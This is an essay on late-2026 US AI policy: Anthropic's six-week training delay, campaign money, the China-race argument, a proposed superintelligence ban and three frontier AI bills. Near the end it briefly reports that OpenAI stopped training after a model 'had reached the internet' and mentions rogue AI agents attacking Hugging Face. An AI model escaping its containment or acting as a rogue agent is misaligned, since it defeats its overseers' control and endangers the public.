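In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer of a six-week wait to slowing to 85. The comparison is fair if the wait is supposed to make AI safe. Lifland sees some value in the wait as practice, because a company that has tried a short wait will know better how to manage a long one.

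### Money and motives

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. These leaders may not expect it to. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and its share price was up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. A single day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect caution to bankrupt the company.

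According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law. Critics could see this as a company asking for rules that suited it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. The employees' letter is harder to explain by self-interest, since many signatories probably own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. Speaking up can also be risky. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's interests.

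AI companies and investors also put money into the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums are pledges and gifts, not final spending. The contest between the industry and its critics was thus also partly a contest between two AI companies. In their Transformer analysis *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed that of the midterms.

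There is no good measurement yet of what the money achieved. A fund's win rate is not a good measure, because donors often support candidates who would have won anyway. Earlier research gives reason to expect little effect on how people vote in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose. They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

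*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Only 1 per cent told a Republican pollster that AI was the reason for their vote. The pollsters asked different questions, and neither result shows what effect the advertisements had. Money can also influence policy without changing any votes, if a legislator drops a bill for fear of a well-funded opponent, and that effect would not appear in the election results.

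### "If we slow down, China wins"

Landemore and Tang regard this as the main argument American companies and officials make against binding rules. It is a strong argument against a long halt by the United States alone. Lifland, who wants development to stop, accepts that making advanced AI safe would take many years and that the American lead over China is much shorter.

The argument that a country must either race or lose narrows the debate when people use it against every kind of restraint, because voters who hear only that choice will not learn that other options exist. An independent audit or a duty to report accidents would delay a company very little, and a six-week delay matters only if the rival is no more than six weeks behind. The argument is also weak against a slowdown that both countries observe, where the difficulty is verifying that neither is cheating.

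Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That leaves out another possible outcome. Worried researchers think the United States and China could both lose control of what they build, in which case nobody wins. Amodei and Lifland both take that danger and Chinese competition seriously, but they disagree about a pause. Amodei rejects one because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause now to show China that the United States is serious, negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed.

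American policy has not always treated China's progress as the overriding danger. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell powerful AI chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The approvals suggest that officials were willing to weigh the help to a rival against other benefits, and they could weigh the benefits of a safety rule against any help it gives China in the same way.

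Chinese officials have their own version of the argument. Beijing described Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China behind.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

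China will now discuss the subject, but neither country has promised anything the other could check. In July the AI Futures Project had proposed that both pause frontier research for a couple of years, a plan that Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likened to a fairy tale. The autumn talks made the plan slightly more realistic, although a reporting channel is much less than a pause.

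### From a statement to bills

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to tie policy to deliberation. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence that should not be lifted without scientific consensus and public support. Its early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

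The signatories did not specify how to measure either condition. If consensus meant that nine in ten researchers put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent, the condition was far from met, since at least half of the researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the risk at 5 per cent or more. A different standard, such as a control method that outside experts had failed to break, might be easier to meet. Public support is also hard to establish, because poll results on AI vary so much with the wording of the questions. Without an agreed measure, supporters of the ban could say indefinitely that the conditions had not been met, and opponents could say that they already had.

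In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought a ban on superintelligence to Congress. They defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that is capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. The ban they announced would be permanent, unlike the one in the Statement. Even if scientists later agreed that superintelligence was safe, Congress would have to pass another law to allow it.

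By 4 December there were also three major proposals to regulate frontier AI without banning it. Hashim and colleagues compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
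| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of them is law, and all bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House, if their majority there stays at 259, and at least 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

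### Is this deliberation working?

The best evidence that humanity is deliberating is the history of the clause on overriding state AI laws, where people with the power to write or influence the law changed their positions after public argument. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), its drafters asked for public comments, and consumer groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected to the clause. By November Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and none of the three December proposals overrides stronger ones. Amodei now opposes overriding state laws broadly, as thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although a leaked draft from his company had supported doing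 so.

Obernolte has not endorsed Trahan's new version, so the bill no longer has sponsors from both parties. The election is also a rival explanation for the change, because the Democrats needed Republican help less once they had won both houses.

An optimist can add that politicians' positions shifted a lot in a year. Campaigners were demanding a legal limit on the growth of AI capabilities when the Statement appeared, and a draft bill with a Republican backer now includes one. Two companies have slowed part of their work, and Trump has gone from calling the danger a hoax to discussing guardrails with Xi.

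A pessimist can accept all this and reply that people were persuaded mostly by events. The sponsors of a bill on rogue AI agents cited the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI stopped training in September because a model had reached the internet. Learning from accidents is better than ignoring them, but it will not protect anyone from a danger whose first clear example is the catastrophe itself. The decisions also involved few people. Trump and six chief executives settled the September accord, while most citizens could contribute only through polls and an election that was largely about other things.

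I think the optimist is right about influence, at least on what politicians are willing to propose, and the pessimist is right about time. While opinion in Washington was changing, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and no federal law yet limits that pace. Anthropic chose to delay its training run by six weeks, and it can start the run in January whether or not anyone outside the company has seen the evidence it redacted.
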